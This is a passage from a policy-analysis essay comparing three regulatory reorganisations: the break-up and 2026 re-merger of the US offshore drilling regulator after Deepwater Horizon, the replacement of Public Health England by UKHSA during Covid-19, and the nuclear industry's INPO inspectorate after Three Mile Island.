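In September 2008 the department's inspector general reported on a group of about 50 revenue employees who collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine of the 19 employees accused of misconduct had taken many gifts from the industry, including trips, parties and event tickets, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Three senior revenue officials had ignored the restrictions on former employees and arranged for two retired colleagues to do consulting work for MMS. The employees in the scandal collected revenue and did not inspect rigs,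 but after the blowout many people remembered the reports as proof that the industry had captured its safety regulator.

### From the blowout to three bodies

The well leaked about 4.9 million barrels before BP more or less capped it in mid-July. On May 19, while it was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed the order to break up MMS. President Obama set up a commission to investigate the disaster three days later, so the administration had chosen this remedy before the main investigation began. The environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* wrongly attributes the split to the commission's recommendation.

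Carrying out the order took almost a year and a half. In June 2010 MMS became an interim bureau known as BOEMRE. The royalty collectors left that October to form the Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which was easy because they already worked separately. Leasing and safety were much harder to separate, and a task force found 49 points where the two would still depend on each other after the split. In October 2011 they became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

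The case for the split was that the regulator's missions conflicted. The government earns no royalties from a well while it is shut down, so an agency head responsible for both revenue and safety has a reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. An official who has to lease as much seabed as possible has a similar reason to keep drillers happy. The administration could also point to Britain and Norway, which had both separated leasing from safety years earlier.

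### Did the combined agency cause the disaster?

Carrigan doubts it. His book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) accepts that combining missions has costs, but Carrigan argues that it can still be better than separating them. According to a review for the Cato Institute, he compared White House ratings of 1,062 federal programmes from 2002 to 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 32 percent lower on average than other regulators. But he thinks the conflict at MMS explains little about Deepwater Horizon, for these reasons:

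- **Reputation.** Politicians generally praised MMS until the explosion. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that.
- **Distance.** The revenue and safety staff had different managers, offices and professions. Critics of MMS before 2010 complained that the two groups cooperated too little, which made it harder to check what companies owed. None of the bills to restructure the agency before the spill proposed splitting it by mission.
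- **Politics.** Congress and successive presidents wanted more drilling. A 1995 law waived royalties on many deepwater leases, although the technology to drill them safely did not yet exist. Polls also showed the public moving towards energy production and away from environmental protection.

MMS's budget included some of the money that companies paid for leases that weren't yet producing oil. Carrigan and Poole argue that this should have made the agency stricter, because it would have collected more by refusing permission to produce. Their argument seems too simple, since companies would stop paying for leases they could never use, but it does weaken the claim that industry money made the agency lenient.

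The praise for MMS is also weak evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's argument that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. But by his count, from 1996 to 2009 MMS testified at only one hearing that discussed regulation substantially, down from 22 in the previous 14 years, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. Congress therefore had little chance of noticing such a problem.

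In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also held that MMS's mix of duties had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals". Demand for lease revenue and pressure from the industry had pushed the agency towards development at the expense of safety. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, described "revenue trumping safety", as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported.

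Both accounts blame politicians' desire for oil and the revenue it brought in. They differ over whether a separate safety agency would have resisted that pressure better. Some of the commission's own examples suggest it would not have. For years MMS had tried to make companies adopt formal systems for managing safety, and the industry had successfully resisted. MMS also gave up a plan to collect more data on accidents after the White House budget office sided with the industry over the cost. A separate safety agency would have needed the budget office's approval too.

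Internal records could help settle whether the agency's structure mattered. If leasing managers often overruled or hurried engineers who wanted stricter conditions on a well, it did. If the pressure came from the secretary's office or from Congress, splitting the agency would not have removed it. It would also help to compare countries' rates of gas leaks and near misses before and after they separated their regulators. But the American figures from before 2010 are not good enough for this. The commission found that the law had never required companies to track or report such events.

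On the available evidence, Carrigan is persuasive about revenue, because the royalty collectors were a thousand miles from the inspectors, but less so about leasing, because the leasing and safety staff shared offices, managers and data. Leasing and safety work did conflict, whether or not that contributed to this accident.

### Inspectors, rules and accidents since the split

In 2010 MMS had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 structures in the Gulf. The number of inspectors grew to around 90 over the next five years, and Congress let the Interior Department pay petroleum engineers and geologists up to 25 percent more. The department still had trouble competing with oil companies for staff. GAO found some progress on hiring and retention, but not enough (Bailey 2016, *GAO reports on Interior staffing*).

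The workload has since changed. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the 2026 order that merged the bureaus, reports nearly 1,300 offshore structures and about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. That is about nine inspections per structure, but the total doesn't show how difficult the inspections were or what inspectors found.

BSEE's most important regulation was the well control rule of 2016. It set standards for designing and monitoring wells, and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves on the seabed that are supposed to seal a well when oil and gas surge up it. The Trump administration loosened parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened it again in 2023. BSEE issued all three versions, so a bureau devoted to safety did not protect the rule from changes of president.

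Injury figures are a poor guide to whether drilling became safer. The commission noted that, among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate. Companies probably failed to report many injuries. If BSEE persuaded them to report more, the figures would get worse even if the rigs became safer.

The accident rate also depends on the denominator. The number of structures in the Gulf has more than halved since 2010, so accidents should have fallen even if each platform stayed just as dangerous. Oil production has risen over the same period, because a few large deepwater platforms now produce most of the oil. The same number of accidents as in 2010 could therefore mean a higher rate per platform but a lower rate per barrel. It would be better to measure injuries per hour worked and blowouts per well drilled.

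No spill close to the size of Deepwater Horizon has followed, but that was likely even without the reforms. If such a blowout happens once in 35 years on average, the chance of avoiding one for the 15 years after October 2011 is about 65 percent. Halving the risk would raise that chance only to 81 percent. Smaller spills also provide little evidence of improvement. In 2017 equipment on the seabed off Louisiana leaked about 16,000 barrels, more than four times the yearly average for 1975 to 2009. One leak does not establish a trend, but it shows that large spills did not end with MMS.

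### GAO's reports on BSEE

Audits of BSEE give a clearer picture, though mostly of its management. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under pre-Deepwater Horizon policies that did not require investigators to plan their work or document their evidence. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so operators did not know what to expect.

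BSEE had even reversed one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers could not push environmental concerns aside. In February 2015 it put those staff back under the regional managers, and GAO found no clear reason for the change. The conflict that the split was meant to end could evidently also arise within the safety bureau.

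A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) blamed the bureau's leaders for starting new safety programmes without listening enough to their own staff. They hired a contractor in 2014 to develop performance measures for the bureau, then repeatedly missed deadlines for reviewing them. Frank Rusco, who directed GAO's work on the subject, was more generous in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. He said BSEE had much improved safety enforcement since 2011, but gave more of the credit to regional employees than to headquarters.

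BSEE eventually fixed most of what GAO had criticised. It issued new manuals and procedures in 2017 and 2018, and all nine recommendations listed with GAO's 2016 report have been closed as implemented. In 2021, GAO found that the bureau had met all its criteria for restructuring offshore oversight, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. Scott Angelle, the director who led much of this work, also loosened the well control rule in 2019, but GAO was judging whether BSEE's procedures were sound and not how strict its rules were.

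The split came about 18 months after the blowout, but BSEE took at least seven years from the same date to replace its procedures for investigating accidents. GAO's estimate that a large merger takes five to seven years seems to apply roughly to a split as well.

### Separating the split from the rules and the money

The government changed the structure, the rules and the budget at about the same time, but the order of events helps to separate them.

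| Date | Structure | Rules and money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Salazar orders the split | Halt to new deepwater wells; $29 million in emergency funds |
| June 2010 | MMS becomes BOEMRE | Notices on equipment testing and plans for a blowout |
| September 2010 | | Request for another $91 million, partly from inspection fees |
| October 2010 | Revenue office separates | Drilling safety rule; workplace safety rule |
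| October 2011 | BOEM and BSEE separate | |
| April 2013 | | Stronger workplace safety rule |

The most important early rules came from a bureau that still combined leasing and safety. The drilling safety rule required more testing of blowout preventers and outside checks on well designs. The workplace safety rule made companies adopt the safety management systems they had resisted for years. MMS and the industry's trade association had worked on such systems since the early 1990s, so this rule was ready when the opportunity came. The revenue office had left the bureau only two weeks before the rules appeared, too late to explain them. Public anger and the president's support are more likely explanations.

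Haste led to two defeats in court. A federal court found the first halt to deepwater drilling too broad, and Salazar had to replace it with a narrower one. The same court later struck down the June notice on equipment testing because MMS had skipped the usual period for public comment, although by then the drilling safety rule included many of the same requirements.

The split changed little in daily work. In 2012 GAO found that BOEM and BSEE still used the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where staff could "walk down the hall" to settle a problem. Carrigan therefore calls the breakup symbolic, but he sees some value in that. Public attention faded quickly. The New York Times and the Washington Post ran more than 200 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in May 2010, and by August the number was approaching its usual level. By March 2011 more Americans put economic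 growth ahead of the environment than had done so before the spill. A symbolic reform satisfied the demand for action without tying the government to a policy the public would soon stop supporting.

That defence is weaker because the split occupied senior officials for 18 months, and BSEE then spent years reorganising itself. The commission called the split a significant improvement but wanted it to go further and create a safety agency with real independence inside the department. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, modelled on the nuclear operators' own inspectorate.

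### The merger of 2026

Salazar had split BOEM and BSEE by departmental order, and Congress never wrote the new structure into law, so another secretary could reverse it the same way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum did so on July 10, 2026, when he signed an order combining the two as the Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays separate. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026) reports that the new agency held its first sale of a seabed mining lease in November, but the director has until April 2027 to settle the agency's internal structure.

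The Interior Department argues that the companies' failures, not the structure of MMS, caused the disaster, but the commission found that both contributed. The department also expects to save money on duplicate managers and computer systems, and promises that existing safety rules will stay in force. Some savings are plausible, but GAO's 2012 findings suggest that the bureaus shared much of what the department now wants to combine from the start.

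The merger keeps royalty collection separate from safety, the separation that mattered least because the two were already far apart under MMS. It reunites leasing and safety, where a conflict was more likely. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, reversing it should also have little effect. The planned job cuts threaten safety more directly. The administration wants to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent while giving them seabed mining to oversee, according to Democrats who have asked GAO to investigate the merger (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

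Former investigators have also warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Most of Congress has been less concerned. Some members seemed not to have heard of the plan when it came out in April (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman (2026), in *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*). Matt Giacona, the merged agency's first acting director, left in September for Halliburton, one of the three companies whose mistakes the commission blamed for the blowout (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

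## Replacing Public Health England during the pandemic

British ministers reorganised public health during the emergency, whereas the American drilling bureaus separated more than a year after BP had capped its well. In August 2020, between the first and second waves of Covid-19, ministers announced the end of Public Health England (PHE). Its replacement, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), took over fully in October 2021, less than two months before the Omicron variant reached the country. The scientific work seems to have survived the change well, but the new agency's first two sets of accounts were so poor that the auditor could give no opinion on them.

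### How far PHE was to blame for the lack of tests

PHE opened in April 2013 as part of a government reorganisation of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which had not followed a disaster. It took over the Health Protection Agency and several smaller bodies. It tracked infectious diseases, dealt with chemical and radiation hazards, and worked on health improvement, which covers problems such as smoking and obesity. Its budget was about £300 million a year. PHE had its own chief executive, but it belonged to the health department and took direction from ministers.

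PHE's scientists developed a working test in January 2020, but the country could not process many tests, and in March the government stopped most testing outside hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examines this period in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (November 19, 2026). According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry attributes the halt to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity and says the halt left policymakers with little data on how the virus was spreading.

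Newspapers and politicians blamed Public Health England (PHE) for many failings during the pandemic. University of Kent's *Public Health England* (2020), a comment by the health policy professor Stephen Peckham, lists the charges as abandoning contact tracing, testing too little, overstating daily deaths and poor leadership. The charge about deaths was fair, because PHE had counted anyone in England who died after a positive test, however long after. A new definition in August 2020 removed more than 5,000 deaths from the national total.

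Matt Hancock, then health secretary, gave a more careful version of the case in May 2025. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that PHE had advised him not to try to test or trace contacts at scale, because planners assumed that a pandemic would eventually infect everybody. He added that most Western countries and the World Health Organization had shared this assumption, so it is hard to blame PHE in particular for it. The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, had already criticised the government as a whole for preparing for the wrong kind of pandemic.

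Hancock's second charge was "operational weakness". In the transcript *22 May 2025* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), he calls PHE "brilliant at the early science" but faults its operations. This is the stronger charge, since PHE did not turn a good test into a large testing programme. But PHE had £300 million a year and could not have paid for mass testing without more money from ministers. A health department witness agreed at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that before the pandemic the department's role in testing was mainly to oversee PHE. The department should therefore have known if PHE lacked the capacity for a large outbreak.

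Ministers had also been warned. In 2016 PHE ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Jonathan Ashworth, Labour's health spokesman, pointed out that ministers had not mentioned pandemics when they set PHE's priorities in 2019 (AOL, *National Institute for Health Protection launched to ‘fight health threats’*, 2020).

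PHE probably deserves a good part of the blame for the slow expansion of testing, and ministers probably deserve at least as much for the lack of capacity. By August 2020, PHE was no longer in charge of mass testing. The health department had taken it over that spring, so closing PHE could not solve the problem that had made it unpopular.

### The change, month by month

PHE's staff learned from the Sunday Telegraph that their organisation would close, according to *Lessons from the demise of Public Health England* (2022), a study based on interviews and published work. Hancock confirmed the news two days later.

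| Date | Reorganisation | Pandemic and other outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Hancock announces a National Institute for Health Protection and puts the existing bodies under one leader | Infections are low but about to rise |
| March 2021 | The institute's name changes to UKHSA | The second wave is receding and vaccination is under way |
| April 2021 | UKHSA comes into legal existence | The Delta variant starts to spread |
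| October 2021 | UKHSA becomes fully operational and PHE closes | Omicron arrives the next month |
| April 2022 | UKHSA gets its first non-executive directors | Free mass testing ends in England |
| June and July 2022 | The advisory board and the audit committee hold their first formal meetings | Mpox is spreading |

The interim institute mainly changed who was in charge. From August 18, 2020, PHE and the other bodies reported to Dido Harding, who already ran NHS Test and Trace, the national testing and tracing service. The Health Foundation's *Government announces creation of new organisation, National Institute for Health Protection* (2020) gives spring 2021 as the date for formalising the institute. The government formally met that date, though The MJ's *Hancock launches dedicated, mission-driven institution to halt future pandemics* reports that the body had been renamed by then. The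 staff and functions moved to it six months later.

### What the new agency contained

UKHSA combined three bodies of very different sizes. PHE contributed its scientists, laboratories and regional health protection teams. The Joint Biosecurity Centre, set up in 2020, analysed data on the spread of the virus. NHS Test and Trace ran mass testing and contact tracing.

NHS Test and Trace was part of the health department, not the NHS. The government allotted it £37 billion over two years, about sixty times PHE's budget in each year, though the programme spent much less. Companies such as Serco and Sitel supplied thousands of call handlers, and consultants filled many jobs at headquarters. This brought in people quickly, much as the TSA had used contractors to recruit its screeners. It also meant that many of the people who had placed the orders and kept the records would leave when their contracts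 ended.

PHE's health improvement work went to other bodies, so the change was a split as well as a merger. In his speech *The future of public health*, Hancock promised only to "consult widely" on this work. The government had therefore decided to close PHE before settling what would happen to a large part of its duties. In October 2021 most of the work passed to a new Office for Health Improvement and Disparities inside the health department, and some went to NHS England.

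Hancock justified the split by arguing that PHE's missions conflicted. He wanted a body with a "single and relentless mission" to guard against external threats, because years can pass between major ones and an agency's attention drifts. There is little evidence that work on obesity crowded out pandemic preparations at PHE, though it plausibly could have, since obesity is a problem every year. If pandemics were missing from PHE's priorities in 2019, ministers had left them out. Hancock himself noted that obesity made Covid-19 more dangerous.

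Hancock also pointed to South Korea and to Germany's Robert Koch Institute. The institute is an awkward model for splitting up Public Health England, since it studies chronic diseases as well as infectious ones. Germany's early advantage in testing came largely from its many private laboratories, which the institute did not run. Hancock acknowledged in the same speech that Britain had lacked a diagnostics industry of that size, but renaming a public body would not create one.

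### Two years without an audit opinion

In January 2023 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, disclaimed UKHSA's first accounts, meaning that it lacked the evidence to form any opinion on them. A disclaimer is worse than a qualified opinion, which an auditor gives after finding particular faults in the accounts. Civil Service World's *UKHSA condemned by MPs for staggering financial failings* reports that the previous disclaimer was in 2006.

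UKHSA could not support its figures for £794 million of stock and £1.5 billion of accruals (costs not yet paid) from NHS Test and Trace, or for £254 million of stockpiled goods from PHE. The National Audit Office's *DHSC annual report and accounts 2021-22* adds that the agency did not properly check its books against its bank statements during its first six months. It also had no board or audit committee in that time. The introduction of new accounting software had gone badly, and temporary staff held some of the most senior posts.

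Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines the NAO's findings, took evidence and reported that July. The committee's *UK Health Security Agency set up with no formal governance* puts the Test and Trace stock that nobody could properly account for at £3.3 billion, far more than the NAO's £794 million, perhaps because the government had used or written down much of the stock. The committee complained that Parliament could not tell whether the agency had spent public money as intended, though it did not show that anyone had stolen the money. It called the failings "completely staggering", and UKHSA replied that its governance had since improved, according to Reuters.

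The minutes of UKHSA's audit committee record the auditors' explanation of what had gone wrong and describe many of the factors as unprecedented. That is a reasonable defence for the stock records. The health department was not being merged with anything, yet it could not count 5 billion items that it had bought for £2.9 billion and stored in containers. Emergency buying would have left poor records under any structure. But the auditors could still give an opinion on the rest of the department's accounts, and appointing a board and checking a bank statement are routine tasks. The NAO also blamed the department for not supporting UKHSA enough. The reorganisation seems to have made bad records unusable by moving them to a new body with new software and few permanent staff.

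The second year was a little better, as UKHSA could now produce lists of its transactions, though the National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care accounts 2022-23* says this took extensive work. The NAO disclaimed the accounts again, partly because the first year's gaps carried over and partly because of the Covid Vaccine Unit, which UKHSA had taken on in October 2022. The government had given UKHSA this unit to absorb before it had sorted out the first three bodies. Dunton's *UKHSA and DHSC accused of 'getting financial-management basics unacceptably wrong'* reports the agency's explanation that a new variant forced it to change its forecast of vaccine demand, so the auditors could not check the unit's figures in time. The Public Accounts Committee's *UK Health Security Agency's financial controls remain unacceptably weak* (2024) criticised both the agency and the department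 for a second year.

UKHSA's accounts partly recovered in their third year, which ended in March 2024, two and a half years after the agency became fully operational. The National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care annual report and accounts 2023-24* credits UKHSA with significant improvements and gives an opinion on its accounts, though a qualified one. The US Department of Homeland Security took a decade to get a clean opinion, but it was many times larger.

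UKHSA was shrinking while it tried to fix its records. PHE had about 6,750 employees in 2021, and UKHSA had about 5,750 in 2023–24. These figures do not measure the cuts well, because PHE's health improvement staff had moved elsewhere and most of the Test and Trace workforce were contractors. Much of the reduction came from ending free mass testing, which the government would presumably have done under PHE too.

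### Variants and outbreaks

UKHSA's early scientific record was much better than its financial accounts. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant on November 24, 2021, when the agency had been fully operational for less than eight weeks. UKHSA classified it as a variant under investigation the next day. By December 10 it had linked test results and genetic data to vaccination records and published estimates of how well vaccines worked against the variant. But home test kits repeatedly ran out on the government's website that month.

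In May 2022 UKHSA found mpox in people who had not travelled to Africa, one of the first signs of an outbreak across many countries. That summer it reported poliovirus in London's sewage, and the NHS offered vaccine boosters to the city's younger children. The agency's advisory board did not hold its first formal meeting until June, so scientists can evidently respond well to an outbreak before their agency has a working board.

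The outbreaks are good evidence that the reorganisation did not badly damage scientific work, but weak evidence that it improved it. PHE had identified the Alpha variant in December 2020 and tracked Delta the following spring, and UKHSA inherited the people and laboratories that did it. Mpox cases also fell in other European countries, as people at risk got vaccinated and changed their behaviour.

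Hancock had also promised a standing capacity to act fast at scale, but the results are disappointing. After mass testing ended, UKHSA closed a very large laboratory at Leamington Spa that had opened only in 2021. In 2023 the Public Accounts Committee found that there was no clear plan for a national emergency stockpile. The government held a national pandemic simulation, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. PHE never faced the same scenario, so even a strong performance in the exercise could not show that UKHSA is the better structure.

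### Acting at once or waiting

Hancock argued for acting at once because winter was coming, nobody could count on a vaccine, and a new influenza might strike during the pandemic. He wanted PHE's science and NHS Test and Trace's capacity under one command. Some of his critics accepted part of this argument. In its statement *Wake up call to prioritise public health*, NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, saw a logic in the single command, but objected that the government as a whole was responsible for many of the failings and that hostile briefings had prepared the way for replacing PHE.

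The Nuffield Trust (2020), a health think tank, thought the plan risked a "major misstep" that would distract staff who should have been preparing for the next stage of the pandemic. It saw no clear argument that the plan would solve the problems Hancock described. Reorganisations take up staff time even in calm years, and PHE's staff spent the second wave not knowing who would employ them.

Most of Britain's 230,000 or more Covid-19 deaths came after the announcement, so there was more to gain from a better structure and more to lose from the distraction of reorganising. Nobody has measured either effect, and both were probably small compared with the effects of lockdown timing, new variants and vaccines. Waiting until the emergency ended would also have been difficult, because ministers could not know when that would be. Free testing lasted until April 2022. By then Hancock had left office,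 and a later health secretary might well have lost interest in the change.

Even so, the government could have had most of what it wanted without closing PHE. The single command started on the day of the speech and needed no new agency, because Harding took charge of the existing bodies. The legal change, the transfer of staff and the new accounting system came later and caused most of the trouble with the accounts. Ministers could have kept the single command, appointed a board and cleaned up the stock records, then moved everyone in 2022. This would have left PHE's staff uncertain about their future for longer, and Harding would still have had to manage bodies with different employers. But it seems better than opening an agency without an audit committee just before a new variant arrived.

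The Inquiry's recommendations also suggest that the structure of the national agency was not the main problem. According to Hits Radio's summary, the Inquiry wants a UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation, reliable financial support for people who isolate, local support plans and better data. A positive test does little good if the person can't afford to stay at home, whichever agency processed it. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), directors of public health, who work for local councils, welcomed the single system but asked the government to define local roles from the start. They also want the NHS and councils to routinely share data down to the postcode. In 2020 Hancock had called these directors "unsung heroes" and promised that the new institute would work closely with them.

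## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American auditors policed themselves in a similar way before Enron, with poor results, but INPO's inspections seem to have been much tougher. Nuclear plants became far more reliable in the decades after INPO opened, though it is harder to say how much of the improvement it caused.

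### The accident and the fear of another

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry account, describes how the plant's second reactor was running at about full power on March 28, 1979, when a pump problem caused a routine automatic shutdown. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident ruined a reactor only three months into commercial service and nearly bankrupted its owner.

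Other utilities had billions of dollars in nuclear plants, and they feared that a second accident would lead the public to demand that every plant be closed. A well-run plant's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. Before Three Mile Island, according to Rees, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

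The presidential commission on the accident said the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", alongside strict federal regulation. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

### How an INPO inspection works

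The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how inspections worked in about 2010:

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only.
2. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watches the operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering and training.
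3. It judges the plant against standards that INPO and the utilities wrote together, which often go beyond the law. It avoids checklists, because they encourage staff to tick boxes.
4. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which means a shutdown. The utility has to say how it will fix each problem, and INPO follows up.
5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. The head of a utility with a plant graded 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with the top grade.

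Each plant goes through this about every two years. Around 40 percent of plants had the top grade in 2010, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, distinguishes less between plants. It put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

The private meeting gives chief executives a personal reason to follow what happens at their reactors. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

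Utilities also face financial pressure through their insurance. They insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, which sees INPO's findings and charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, but had never needed to as of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

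INPO opened about nine months after the accident, but this system took much longer to develop. INPO first gave chief executives an overall assessment of each plant in 1983 and added the numerical grades later. Its authority over a large utility was still in doubt in 1987.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's first major test was the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In a December 1984 evaluation, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company did not solve the problems.

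On March 24, 1987, someone told the NRC that operators had been seen asleep in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC blamed managers as well as operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the agency later proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 present or former operators, the first individuals it had ever penalised.

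INPO then had much more leverage. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO visited in October 1987 and found little sign that anyone had held corporate managers accountable. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company about its "serious performance problems". Philadelphia Electric's president resigned in February 1988, and other senior executives also lost their jobs. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

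*Changing Business as Usual* presents this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power, and suggests that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. The NRC's notice points instead to the report of sleeping operators. Either way, INPO had pressed the company privately for more than two years without success. It got the managers removed only after the NRC had closed the plant, when the company was losing money every day and needed approval to reopen.

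### Performance since 1980

The figures below come from INPO's 2007 report and its contribution to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93% |
| Automatic shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants | Recently up from record lows |
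| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About a seventh of the 1980s level | Near its all-time low |

The output figure for 2024 is a slightly different measure, which excludes losses that plant managers could not control. Shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities took steps to reverse the increase.

Automatic shutdowns are a useful measure of safety, partly because the accident at Three Mile Island began with one. The measure is incomplete because a shutdown also means that the protective system worked.

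The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent. Even if the risk had stayed at that level, there would have been about a one in four chance of no severe accident between 1985 and 2026.

### How much credit INPO deserves

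All the utilities joined INPO, so researchers can't compare inspected American plants with uninspected ones, as they could with the firms in the audit board's case. Another test would be whether plants improved more after a bad INPO grade than similar plants with a slightly better one, but INPO keeps the grades secret.

The improvement has several other explanations. After Three Mile Island the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Many reactors were also new in the early 1980s, and their owners were still learning to run them. Some of the worst performers later closed, which raised the average without making any other plant safer.

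Deregulation also changed reactor owners' incentives. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. A regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers, but the new owners lost income whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. After the sales, safety improved and the sold reactors generated more electricity. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), makes the weaker claim that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

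INPO inspected both groups throughout, so its inspections alone can't easily explain a difference between them. Ownership and prices probably account for some of the later progress, but they can't explain any progress made before the sales began. Hausman's comparison also has a weakness, because the buyers often ran many reactors, and their experience, rather than market prices, may have led to the improvements.

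Her result does suggest why self-regulation was easier to sustain in nuclear power than in many other industries. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. On Place's figure, INPO would have paid for itself by preventing one shutdown a year for every ten reactors. Even without INPO, utilities had good reason to reduce shutdowns, but INPO could show them how other plants had done it.

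Wolak and Taylor, who looked to nuclear power for lessons on regulating banks, count INPO's monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons for the industry's relative success. That seems right. The case for INPO's contribution is strongest in training, sharing information about faults, and getting the attention of chief executives, because the NRC did much less of this work. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much INPO contributed.

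### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years despite INPO's regular inspections and the presence of NRC inspectors stationed at the plant. The NRC had also let the owner postpone an inspection of the lid for several weeks.

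INPO issued a report on the safety culture at Davis-Besse that year, and its inspectors later checked what every other plant had done in response. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

Still, the Davis-Besse case shows how the performance figures can mislead. A plant that puts off cleaning and inspecting its reactor lid spends less time shut down, so its output looks better while the danger grows. INPO's job is to look for problems that such figures hide, and it did not do this well enough at Davis-Besse.

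INPO argues that staff speak frankly to its inspectors only because the reports stay private, which is plausible. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and it must make sure that the NRC learns of any violation the law requires a utility to report. But people who live near a plant can't find out its grade, and outsiders can't tell whether INPO has become lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

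### Dependence on the NRC

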